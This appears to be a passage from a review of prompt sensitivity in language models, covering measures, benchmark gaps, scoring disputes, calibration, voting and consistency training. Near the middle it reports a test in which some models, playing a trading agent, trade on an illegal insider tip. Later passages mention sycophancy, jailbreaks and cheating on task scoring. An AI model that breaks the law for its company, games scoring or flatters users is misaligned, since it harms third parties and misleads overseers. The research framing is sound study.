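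Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, introduced an index that also works for free-form replies. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be prompts with the same meaning, $y_j$ the model's reply to $x_j$, and $L_j$ the number of tokens in that reply. The index $\psi$ for this set of prompts is the average, over every ordered pair of different prompts, of a change in log probability per token:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{\left|\ln P(y_j \mid x_i) - \ln P(y_j \mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}, \qquad \psi = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\, d_{ij}.$$

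Each term $d_{ij}$ measures how much the probability of a reply changes when another wording replaces the prompt that produced it. Suppose the first of two prompts produces a one-token reply that has a probability of 0.8 under that prompt and 0.4 under the second. The second prompt produces a two-token reply that has a probability of 0.5 under that prompt and 0.1 under the first. The two terms are $\ln 2 = 0.69$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 5 = 0.80$, and their average is 0.75. The index can be above zero even if every prompt produces the same text, because the probability of that text may differ between prompts. The index covers the whole reply, whereas Liu and Chu's measure covers only the next token.

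### Gaps on benchmarks

Some early studies found very large differences in scores between prompts. According to Sadrieh's review of the field, Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats, though typical gaps were smaller. The review also describes a test in which the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 9.4% with its worst prompt, about 45 points less than with its best.

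Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, changes to the template gave index values between 0.81 and 1.67, far higher than those from spelling errors or paraphrases. On open-ended requests, template changes gave values no higher than 0.37, and paraphrases had the largest effect in six of the eight models.

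Many benchmarks put a few solved examples before each question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates these examples, trying 30 characters such as commas, hashes and line breaks. Scores on MMLU varied by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. By choosing the character, they could rank any of the three models first. A larger model was no more robust on a test of common sense, where scores varied by 29.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 40 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

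GPT-4o had the widest range on MMLU, 45.6 points, from 33.0% with question marks to 78.6% with the "@" sign. Its average over the 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The scores for most of the other characters must have been much closer together.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, compared several kinds of edit on six multiple-choice tests. For each kind, they measured the fall in accuracy from the original wording to the worst version. The table gives the average fall in percentage points for five of their eight models:

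| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level edits | Characters added around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical edit did less harm. Word-level edits hurt every model, but paraphrases made almost no difference except in GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be robust to paraphrases, or that GPT-4o, which wrote them, may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. Reasoning in writing helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its average loss from three word-level edits from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

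### Edits that change the request

A range measures prompt sensitivity only if every prompt asks for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a strict standard, requiring all versions to have the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. The "added context" in Romanou and colleagues' test included personas and emotional phrases, which a model might reasonably treat as new instructions.

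Medical questions are a difficult case because a small change in wording can alter the clinical meaning. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several medical models by replacing terms with synonyms and rearranging sentences. One question described a 72-year-old smoker with wheezing, a barrel chest and increased sputum. A model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease for the original question and the synonym version, but chose pulmonary edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, for the rearranged version.

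Alkaeed concludes that models usually cope with simple synonyms but often fail when the sentence structure changes. However, the synonyms came from a program, and some change the meaning. One of Alkaeed's examples replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope". The models are also old. A study that Alkaeed cites found that order had a much smaller effect on GPT-4, whose accuracy fell by about 2.8% when the answer options changed places.

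The gene-selection test in *When Stability Fails* shows how an instruction change can look like prompt sensitivity. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each picked 20 genes from a table, ten times per prompt at temperature 0. In a ranking test with nearly the same prompt, each model made identical selections every time. The paper used the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either, to compare each model's selections under two prompts. The index was 0.74 for GPT-5.2 (17 shared genes), 0.08 for Gemini (3) and 1.00 for Claude (all 20).

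Gemini therefore appears by far the most sensitive, but it may have been following a different instruction, since the second prompt's instructions were to rank mainly by effect size and use the statistics only to break ties. Claude's perfect score doesn't prove its answers were good, because its list in the similar ranking test shared no genes with the statistical reference.

### Differences due to chance

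Even if wording has no effect, the best and worst prompts will get different scores by chance. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the wording. If researchers try 12 prompts, the best and worst scores will differ by about 15 points on average. With 30 prompts and the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, the expected gap is less than 2 points, so chance cannot explain the results of the delimiter study.

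Some recent models' answers vary considerably between identical runs. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs. If researchers had used one wording in the first run and another in the third, they might have attributed the difference of 20 percentage points to the wording. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of 25 valid problems at least once in three runs, but only 16 of them every time. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run.

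The size of the noise depends on the model as well as the task. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict survey respondents' answers from their profiles, with ten runs at a temperature of 0.2. On a question about vaccine safety, agreement between runs was 0.97 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash but 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

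*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates the effect of chance using ten random seeds and, separately, the effect of wording using 30 versions of the prompt at temperature 0. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of their prompts only once. They estimate that prompt edits account for more than 25% of the variance in whether commercial models answered correctly, and about half for most open models, but they describe such figures as upper bounds because the figures include random variation.

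*AlienBench* (2026), a test of how novel models' ideas are, asked for a description of an alien creature using an original prompt and five paraphrases. Depending on the wording, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 3.80 and 6.57, and GPT-6 Astra between 2.13 and 5.07. Claude scored highest with the original prompt, but GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher with some of the paraphrases. Part of this variation may be chance, since the test collected only ten responses to each paraphrase. One paraphrase also stated that the creature had evolved on its planet, which might lead a model to a different kind of answer.

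Uncertainty can also hide an effect. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 graded the same 234 items with five prompts. Its agreement with human graders ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, where 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The paper calls the model stable because the confidence intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of stability, since comparing the grades item by item could detect smaller differences. The prompts also differed in more than wording. For example, one asked for step-by-step reasoning.

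### The dispute over scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact* that the scoring methods are a bigger problem than the models. They tested seven models, including Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 templates on each of six benchmarks. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, without looking at what it would write. For open-ended questions, a program usually compares the reply with a reference answer using fixed rules. Either method can mark a model wrong when its actual reply is correct but takes an unexpected form.

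Hua and colleagues scored the models with these methods, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each reply had the same meaning as the correct answer. On a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under the probability method ranged from 25% to 90% between templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the fixed rules recognised equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results.

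This is strong evidence that scoring created much of the apparent sensitivity on some benchmarks. But the study's human check shows that rewording still changed many answers. For each benchmark, people graded one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. For the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond, that share was 48%. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so sampling can't explain these changes.

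Sadrieh makes the opposite criticism, that the probability method can hide sensitivity. The model's answer counts as correct as long as the correct option stays slightly more probable than the others, even if the model would write something quite different under another wording. Both criticisms can be true, because the method doesn't measure what the model writes and so can make the variation look larger or smaller than it is.

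### Stable averages and changed answers

If rewording a prompt corrects some answers and makes about as many others wrong, the average score barely changes. Sadrieh measured how often this happens in four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them in several ways. The test used 11 datasets with 5 to 15 templates each, and the models always picked the most probable token.

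The global span is the gap between the best and worst templates' average scores on a dataset. The local span is the gap between the best and worst scores on a single example, averaged over all the examples. Sadrieh's interaction fraction is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}.$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions under two templates. It gets four right under both, three only under the first, two only under the second, and one under neither. The averages are 70% and 60%, so the global span is 0.1. But the result depends on the template for five of the ten questions, so the local span is 0.5 and the interaction fraction is 0.8. If the first template were at least as good as the second on every question, the fraction would be 0.

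The interaction fraction averaged 54%. Sadrieh concludes that the interaction between phrasing and example accounts for more than half of the variability on individual examples, and that comparing average scores does not reveal it. The fraction was above 70% for deciding whether one statement follows from another and for deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, where a few templates did badly on almost every example. The fraction was 66% for the smallest Qwen model and 41% for the largest, and 57% and 53% for the two Llama models.

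Sadrieh calculated the 54% from gaps between the best and worst scores, so it isn't strictly a share of variance. With many templates, one unusual reply can produce a large gap on an example. Sadrieh also scored replies by how closely their words matched a reference answer, so the figure may include some of the scoring artefacts that Hua and colleagues describe. In Hua and colleagues' human check, which doesn't have this problem, averages also stayed steady while individual answers changed.

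### Where people agree on the meaning

People's answers also depend on wording. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Of those told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with only 22% of those told that 400 people would die under it. Some sensitivity to wording is not unique to language models, but models can also be sensitive to changes that people consider irrelevant.

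Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested a request that leaves little room for interpretation. They asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words on 100 tasks, with three replies per task and wording. A program counted the words, so it didn't matter how a model phrased its answer, although any heading counted towards the total. The table gives the share of replies with the right length, averaged over 11 models that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro:

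| Instruction, where N is the number of words | Correct length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

The second instruction scored 49.2% when the researchers ran it again, so chance probably doesn't explain the larger differences. Negative wording doesn't fully explain them either, because in a comparison of nine models, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7%, compared with 54.9% for the plain instruction. The wording also affected how the models ranked. With "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third.

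Human readers broadly agreed on what the instructions meant. In some cases they all agreed on an exact count, even though the models' success rates differed widely. The comparison did not test how well people could follow the instructions, and people might also miss the target more often when the wording is awkward.

### Reworded tests of conduct

Researchers have also tested whether wording changes what a model is willing to do. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines how models weigh protecting a subject against the consequences of doing so. As a check on the results, Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 prompts, and two judges removed any rewrite that changed the meaning or barely changed the wording, leaving 262 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. The paper reports that its findings were robust to these rewrites but notes that other rewordings could still have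 an effect. Because each prompt was rewritten only once, the test was also unlikely to find the rewording that would change the answers most.

The Aithos Foundation's blog post *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* describes much larger effects. In the test, a model plays a trading agent that receives an illegal tip and could use it to save its company. Aithos wrote 36 versions with different names, punctuation, formatting or phrasing, and ran each 300 times on seven models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B never traded on the tip. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B all traded on it in some versions. For three of these four, the rate went from 0% in one version to between 70% and 88% in another.

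The rate at which Llama 3.3 broke the law differed by 88.7 percentage points between the highest and lowest versions of the prompt. Changing only the company's name from Meridian Partners to Phoenix Asset Management raised the rate from 43.0% to 88.3%. With 300 runs per version, the margin of error is at most about 6 points, so these differences are far too large to be chance. Some of the full rewrites also changed minor facts, such as the size of the stock's loss or the nature of the expected deal, but the company's name was irrelevant to what the model should have decided.

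The four models that broke the law did so more often in the original scenario, which came from a well-known paper, than on average across the versions. Aithos suggests that the rewrites may have removed subtle cues that encouraged the models to trade, or that the models may have seen the paper in training and imitated the behaviour it described. If the models were imitating the paper, a published scenario can overstate how often a model would misbehave in a similar situation it had never seen. A test with only one wording could also miss the problem, since three of the models had at least one version in which they never broke the law.

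## Methods that reduce unwanted variation

A good method brings the output distributions $p(\cdot \mid x)$ and $p(\cdot \mid x')$ closer together when prompts $x$ and $x'$ ask for the same thing, but leaves them apart when the prompts ask for different things. For example, doubling a space in "Answer in Spanish" should not change a model's reply, but replacing "Spanish" with "English" should. Similarly, *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models for consistency, aims for models to disregard a user's background when it is irrelevant to the task but still use legitimate context.

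A model could become perfectly consistent by ignoring its input. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a case of this. The researchers trained a model that answers questions about medical images, using only a penalty for treating paraphrases differently. It learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. They then added a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

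$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

The consistency term is the KL divergence between the two output distributions, averaged over both directions. The accuracy term is $-\ln p(y \mid x)$ for the right answer $y$, and $\lambda$ is its weight. A model that outputs "Yes" for every prompt does well on the consistency term but badly on the accuracy term.

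### Calibration

Some methods leave the model as it is and correct its output. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) replaces the question with text that has no content, such as "N/A". No answer is right for such an input, so any preference the model shows must come from the rest of the prompt. Dividing by the content-free probabilities $p_{\text{cf}}$ removes that preference:

$$\tilde p(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{cf}}(y)}.$$

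Suppose a model prompted with a template for sorting reviews gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 when the review is "N/A". For a real review, it gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing each of these by the corresponding "N/A" probability gives 0.86 and 1.33, or 0.39 and 0.61 after rescaling to sum to 1, so the answer changes from "positive" to "negative".

"N/A" is not always neutral. In tests of whether one text follows from another, *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that putting "N/A" in place of both texts biased the model towards "yes, it follows", perhaps because the two strings match. Batch calibration uses $B$ real inputs instead, and subtracts each answer's average log probability over the batch:

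$$\hat y_i = \arg\max_y \left[\ln p(y \mid x_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \ln p(y \mid x_b)\right].$$

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compared several methods on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each in ten formats. Batch calibration raised average accuracy in all eight open models and significantly reduced the range of accuracy across formats in six. It did worse when the researchers changed the tasks so that 90% of the examples belonged to one class. The method assumes that answers are about equally common, so it treated a frequent right answer as a bias.

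Calibration also needs a fixed list of answers, so it can't be used for open-ended questions such as "Why is the sky blue?" Because it applies the same correction to every question, it can remove a template's general bias but not the interaction between template and question, which by Sadrieh's measure accounts for about half of the variation on individual examples.

### Prompt search and voting

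In prompt search, a program tries many versions of an instruction on sample questions and keeps the one that scores best. According to *Beyond Magic Words*, most search methods reward accuracy with one exact wording, so a small paraphrase of the winning prompt can change the results considerably. Search helps developers who control the instruction, but users can still word their questions differently. Sadrieh adds that developers have to repeat the search for every new task.

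Another option is to ask the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer. In Venkatesh's test with ten apples, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, 10, 10, 8 and 8 to five wordings, so a vote would end in a tie between 10 and 8. The correct answer was 10, so the vote would have been right if the first wording had also produced 10, but wrong if it had produced 8, even though two wordings gave the correct answer.

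Voting helps when each wording is more likely to be right than wrong and the errors are independent. If there are two possible answers and each of five wordings has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.84.$$

Voting makes the result worse when each wording is more likely to produce a wrong answer than a right one. If five wordings each have an independent 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 32% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that no edit can change the outcome as long as a majority of the voters keep the same answer under every edit, though that answer may still be wrong. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) combined 1, 3, 5 and 10 phrasings for a question-sorting task. Average agreement rose to 0.95 with ten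 phrasings, but the paper warns that voting can also reinforce an error that the phrasings share.

Voting across five phrasings requires five runs of the model, although a server can reuse the KV cache for any text they share at the beginning. Seleznyov and colleagues tried voting on ten tasks with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which were already fairly stable. The average range between formats fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. For the smaller models, they averaged the probabilities from several formats instead of counting votes. This lowered accuracy because one bad format could pull down the average.

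Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, explain why averaging cannot remove a shared error. They studied models that control a simulated robot from a camera image and a written instruction. Let $a^\star$ be a correct action, and let $a_k = a^\star + b_k + \varepsilon_k$ be the action under phrasing $k$, where $b_k$ is the systematic error the phrasing causes and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise with an average of zero. The expected squared error of the average action $\bar a$ is

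$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar a - a^\star\rVert^2 = \left\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k \right\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon_k \rVert^2.$$

Using more phrasings reduces random error, but it reduces systematic error only if the errors from different phrasings partly cancel. In one set of tasks, a robot model called OpenVLA succeeded 85.6% of the time with its training instructions and 47.6% with a paraphrase. Choosing the most central of the actions from three paraphrases raised the paraphrase success rate to only 53.2%. OpenVLA is an extreme case because its developers had fine-tuned it on a single wording per task. A chat model has seen many wordings, so its errors may cancel more often. In a related robot model, running four phrasings together still took about three times as long as running one.

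### Three kinds of training

Training costs more at the start but adds nothing to the cost of each reply. The simplest approach is to train on many phrasings of each instruction, all with the right answer. If $x_{j,l}$ is example $j$ written in template $l$, and $y_{j,l}$ is the answer that template asks for, the loss is the average over a batch of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\ln p(y_{j,l} \mid x_{j,l}).$$

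It is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability under every template. Nothing in it compares the templates directly.

PPCL, a consistency method, adds a penalty when two templates of the same example lead to different output distributions, $p$ and $q$. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from their average $m = \frac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

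$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p, q), \qquad \text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(q \,\|\, m).$$

If two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under one template and 0.5 each under another, the divergence is 0.10. It is zero if the templates give identical probabilities, even if both favour the wrong answer, so the first term is still necessary.

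CoIN, a contrastive method, works on hidden states. It takes the state $h$ for an example, the state $h^+$ for the same example in another template, and states $h^-$ for different examples. With $\text{sim}$ for cosine similarity and a small constant $\tau$, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\ln \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_{h^-} e^{\text{sim}(h,h^-)/\tau}}.$$

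The loss falls as $h$ becomes more similar to $h^+$ and less similar to the other examples. With $\tau = 0.05$ and two other examples, the loss is 0.24 if $h$ has a similarity of 0.9 to $h^+$ and 0.8 to each of the others, and 1.10 if all three similarities are 0.9. Giving every input the same hidden state would therefore not make the loss small.

### Conflicting gradients

Sadrieh trained the four Llama and Qwen models with these methods on 48 datasets and tested them on other kinds of task. The study used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, for the two small models and LoRA for the two 8-billion-parameter models. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, which takes fewer computing resources.

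During training, the gradient gives the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each template of the same examples. The gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters in Llama-3.2-1B and 63% in Llama-3.1-8B. If the signs were random, at least two of five templates would disagree on 94% of the parameters, so the gradients agreed much more often than they would by chance. In Llama-3.2-1B, averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. The conflict was greatest in the early layers, which fits the evidence that early layers represent wording more than meaning.

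Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES replaces the plain average with three steps:

1. For each template, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining entries from all the templates and keep the sign of the sum.
3. Average only the entries with that sign.

Suppose the entries for one parameter are 0.6, 0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and 0.01, and the first step removes the last one. The rest add up to 0.5, so the sign is positive. The merged value is the average of the positive entries, 0.6 and 0.5, which is 0.55. The plain average of all five entries would have been 0.10. Prompt-DARE, a variant, removes a random 20% of entries and enlarges the rest by a quarter to compensate.

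The first number in each cell below is the average score, from 0 to 1, for how closely the replies matched the reference answers. The second is the variance of that score across templates for the same example, leaving out examples that the model never solved.

| Training | Llama 1B | Qwen 0.6B | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 0.481, 0.149 | 0.521, 0.133 | 0.638, 0.036 | 0.585, 0.033 |
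| Many templates, shuffled | 0.522, 0.114 | 0.548, 0.124 | 0.658, 0.031 | 0.599, 0.033 |
| Many templates, one per batch | 0.540, 0.115 | 0.539, 0.124 | 0.649, 0.029 | 0.580, 0.033 |
| PPCL | 0.521, 0.124 | 0.511, 0.143 | 0.655, 0.022 | 0.569, 0.036 |
| CoIN | 0.510, 0.119 | 0.545, 0.130 | 0.643, 0.035 | 0.594, 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.500, 0.067 | 0.541, 0.056 | 0.643, 0.026 | 0.550, 0.034 |

Training on many templates gave the highest average score in every model. Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance in the two small models. It lowered the average score by 0.7 points in Qwen and 2.2 points in Llama compared with shuffled templates.

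The benefit of gradient merging did not carry over to the larger models. In Llama 8B, PPCL had the lowest variance, and in Qwen 8B, gradient merging lowered the score without reducing the variance. Sadrieh suggests that merging LoRA updates one parameter at a time fails because updates from different templates don't share a coordinate system. But the larger models differed from the small ones in both size and training method, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

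Gradient merging did not reliably improve scores on the worst template either. Llama 1B's average score on each dataset's worst template was 0.30 with Prompt-TIES and 0.37 with one template per batch. HellaSwag, where a few bad templates cause most of the variation, was the only dataset where merging did not give the lowest variance.

Lower variance can also mean that a model is wrong more consistently. Sadrieh looked at six difficult examples. On four of them, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template, but one of those answers was wrong. Variance may even fall because the model got worse, since an example that it sometimes solved before training and never solves afterwards no longer counts toward the variance.

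### Why the added losses transferred poorly

PPCL and CoIN mostly did no better than plain training on many templates, although each changed the quantity it targeted. In each of the two Llama models, PPCL made output distributions more alike than any other method did on new examples from the training tasks, but it lost this advantage on unseen tasks.

CoIN separated examples by meaning at the last token of the correct answer, where its loss applied. At the last token of the prompt, where the model starts to answer, the separation was no better than with simpler methods. Sadrieh then moved the loss to the last prompt token in the two small models. The separation there rose to 0.61 in both, from 0.21 and 0.08, but the average score fell by 0.4 points in Llama and 4.4 in Qwen, and the variance did not improve. Bringing hidden states closer together did not make the answers more stable, even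 though Liu and Chu made a model's outputs more alike by patching identical states into it. A loss shapes the states only for the prompts used in training, whereas patching changes them directly for the prompt being tested.

Other studies give mixed support. Seleznyov and colleagues found that LoRA training on varied formats raised accuracy but significantly reduced the range in only one of eight models, and that adding a Jensen–Shannon penalty worsened both. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work that trained a few extra prompt vectors to make the model's internal representations of equivalent instructions more similar, which consistently improved results on new phrasings. Sadrieh did not tune CoIN's settings, so better tuning might have helped it.

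Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, also recommend training on many templates before trying extra losses. They prefer one template per batch, while Sadrieh's thesis favors shuffling, so the best arrangement remains uncertain. With every method they tried, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of the model's performance.

### Does the model still follow instructions?

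Plain training on many phrasings does not teach a model to ignore instructions, because a template that asks for a different answer format can be paired with a different target. PPCL and CoIN compare only templates that share the same answer, so they do not directly train the model to distinguish prompts that ask the same question but make different requests, such as "Answer in English" and "Answer in Spanish".

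A related kind of consistency training teaches models to ignore misleading hints. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same with and without text such as a leading question. Matching its outputs and matching its hidden states each made it less sycophantic.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied four consistency training methods to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to see what else the training removes besides unwanted variation. They used hints like "I believe the answer is B". On questions the models got wrong without a hint, they followed both right and wrong hints more than half the time before training, and far less often afterwards. The drop for right hints was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points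 larger than the drop for wrong ones. The training worked much less well when the hint came after the answer options, because in training it had always come before the question.

This is only indirect evidence that consistency training weakens obedience. A hint without evidence is not an instruction, and by the pocket-calculator standard in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, a model should ignore it whether or not it is right. But the result does show that a model can learn to give less weight to a whole type of text, even when that text is useful. Consistency training can also have the opposite side effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied seven methods to 108 models that had learned various kinds of bad behaviour. The training generally reduced attempts to cheat on a task's scoring but increased sycophancy.

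Li and colleagues tested more directly whether the robot model OpenVLA still followed instructions. After training on 210 phrasings of ten instructions, it succeeded 83.6% of the time with a paraphrase, compared with 50.8% after the same amount of training on the original wordings. They then gave it the instruction for a different task in the same scene, where a model that ignored instructions would still complete the original task. OpenVLA did so only 2.8% of the time, almost the same as the 2.4% before training.

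Comparable tests with a persona, a language or an output format are hard to find, and Sadrieh, Seleznyov and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues did not run one. The four prompts about the sky would make a simple test. After training, paraphrases of each prompt should get more similar replies, but replies to the pirate prompt should still sound like a pirate, and replies to the Spanish prompts should still be in Spanish.
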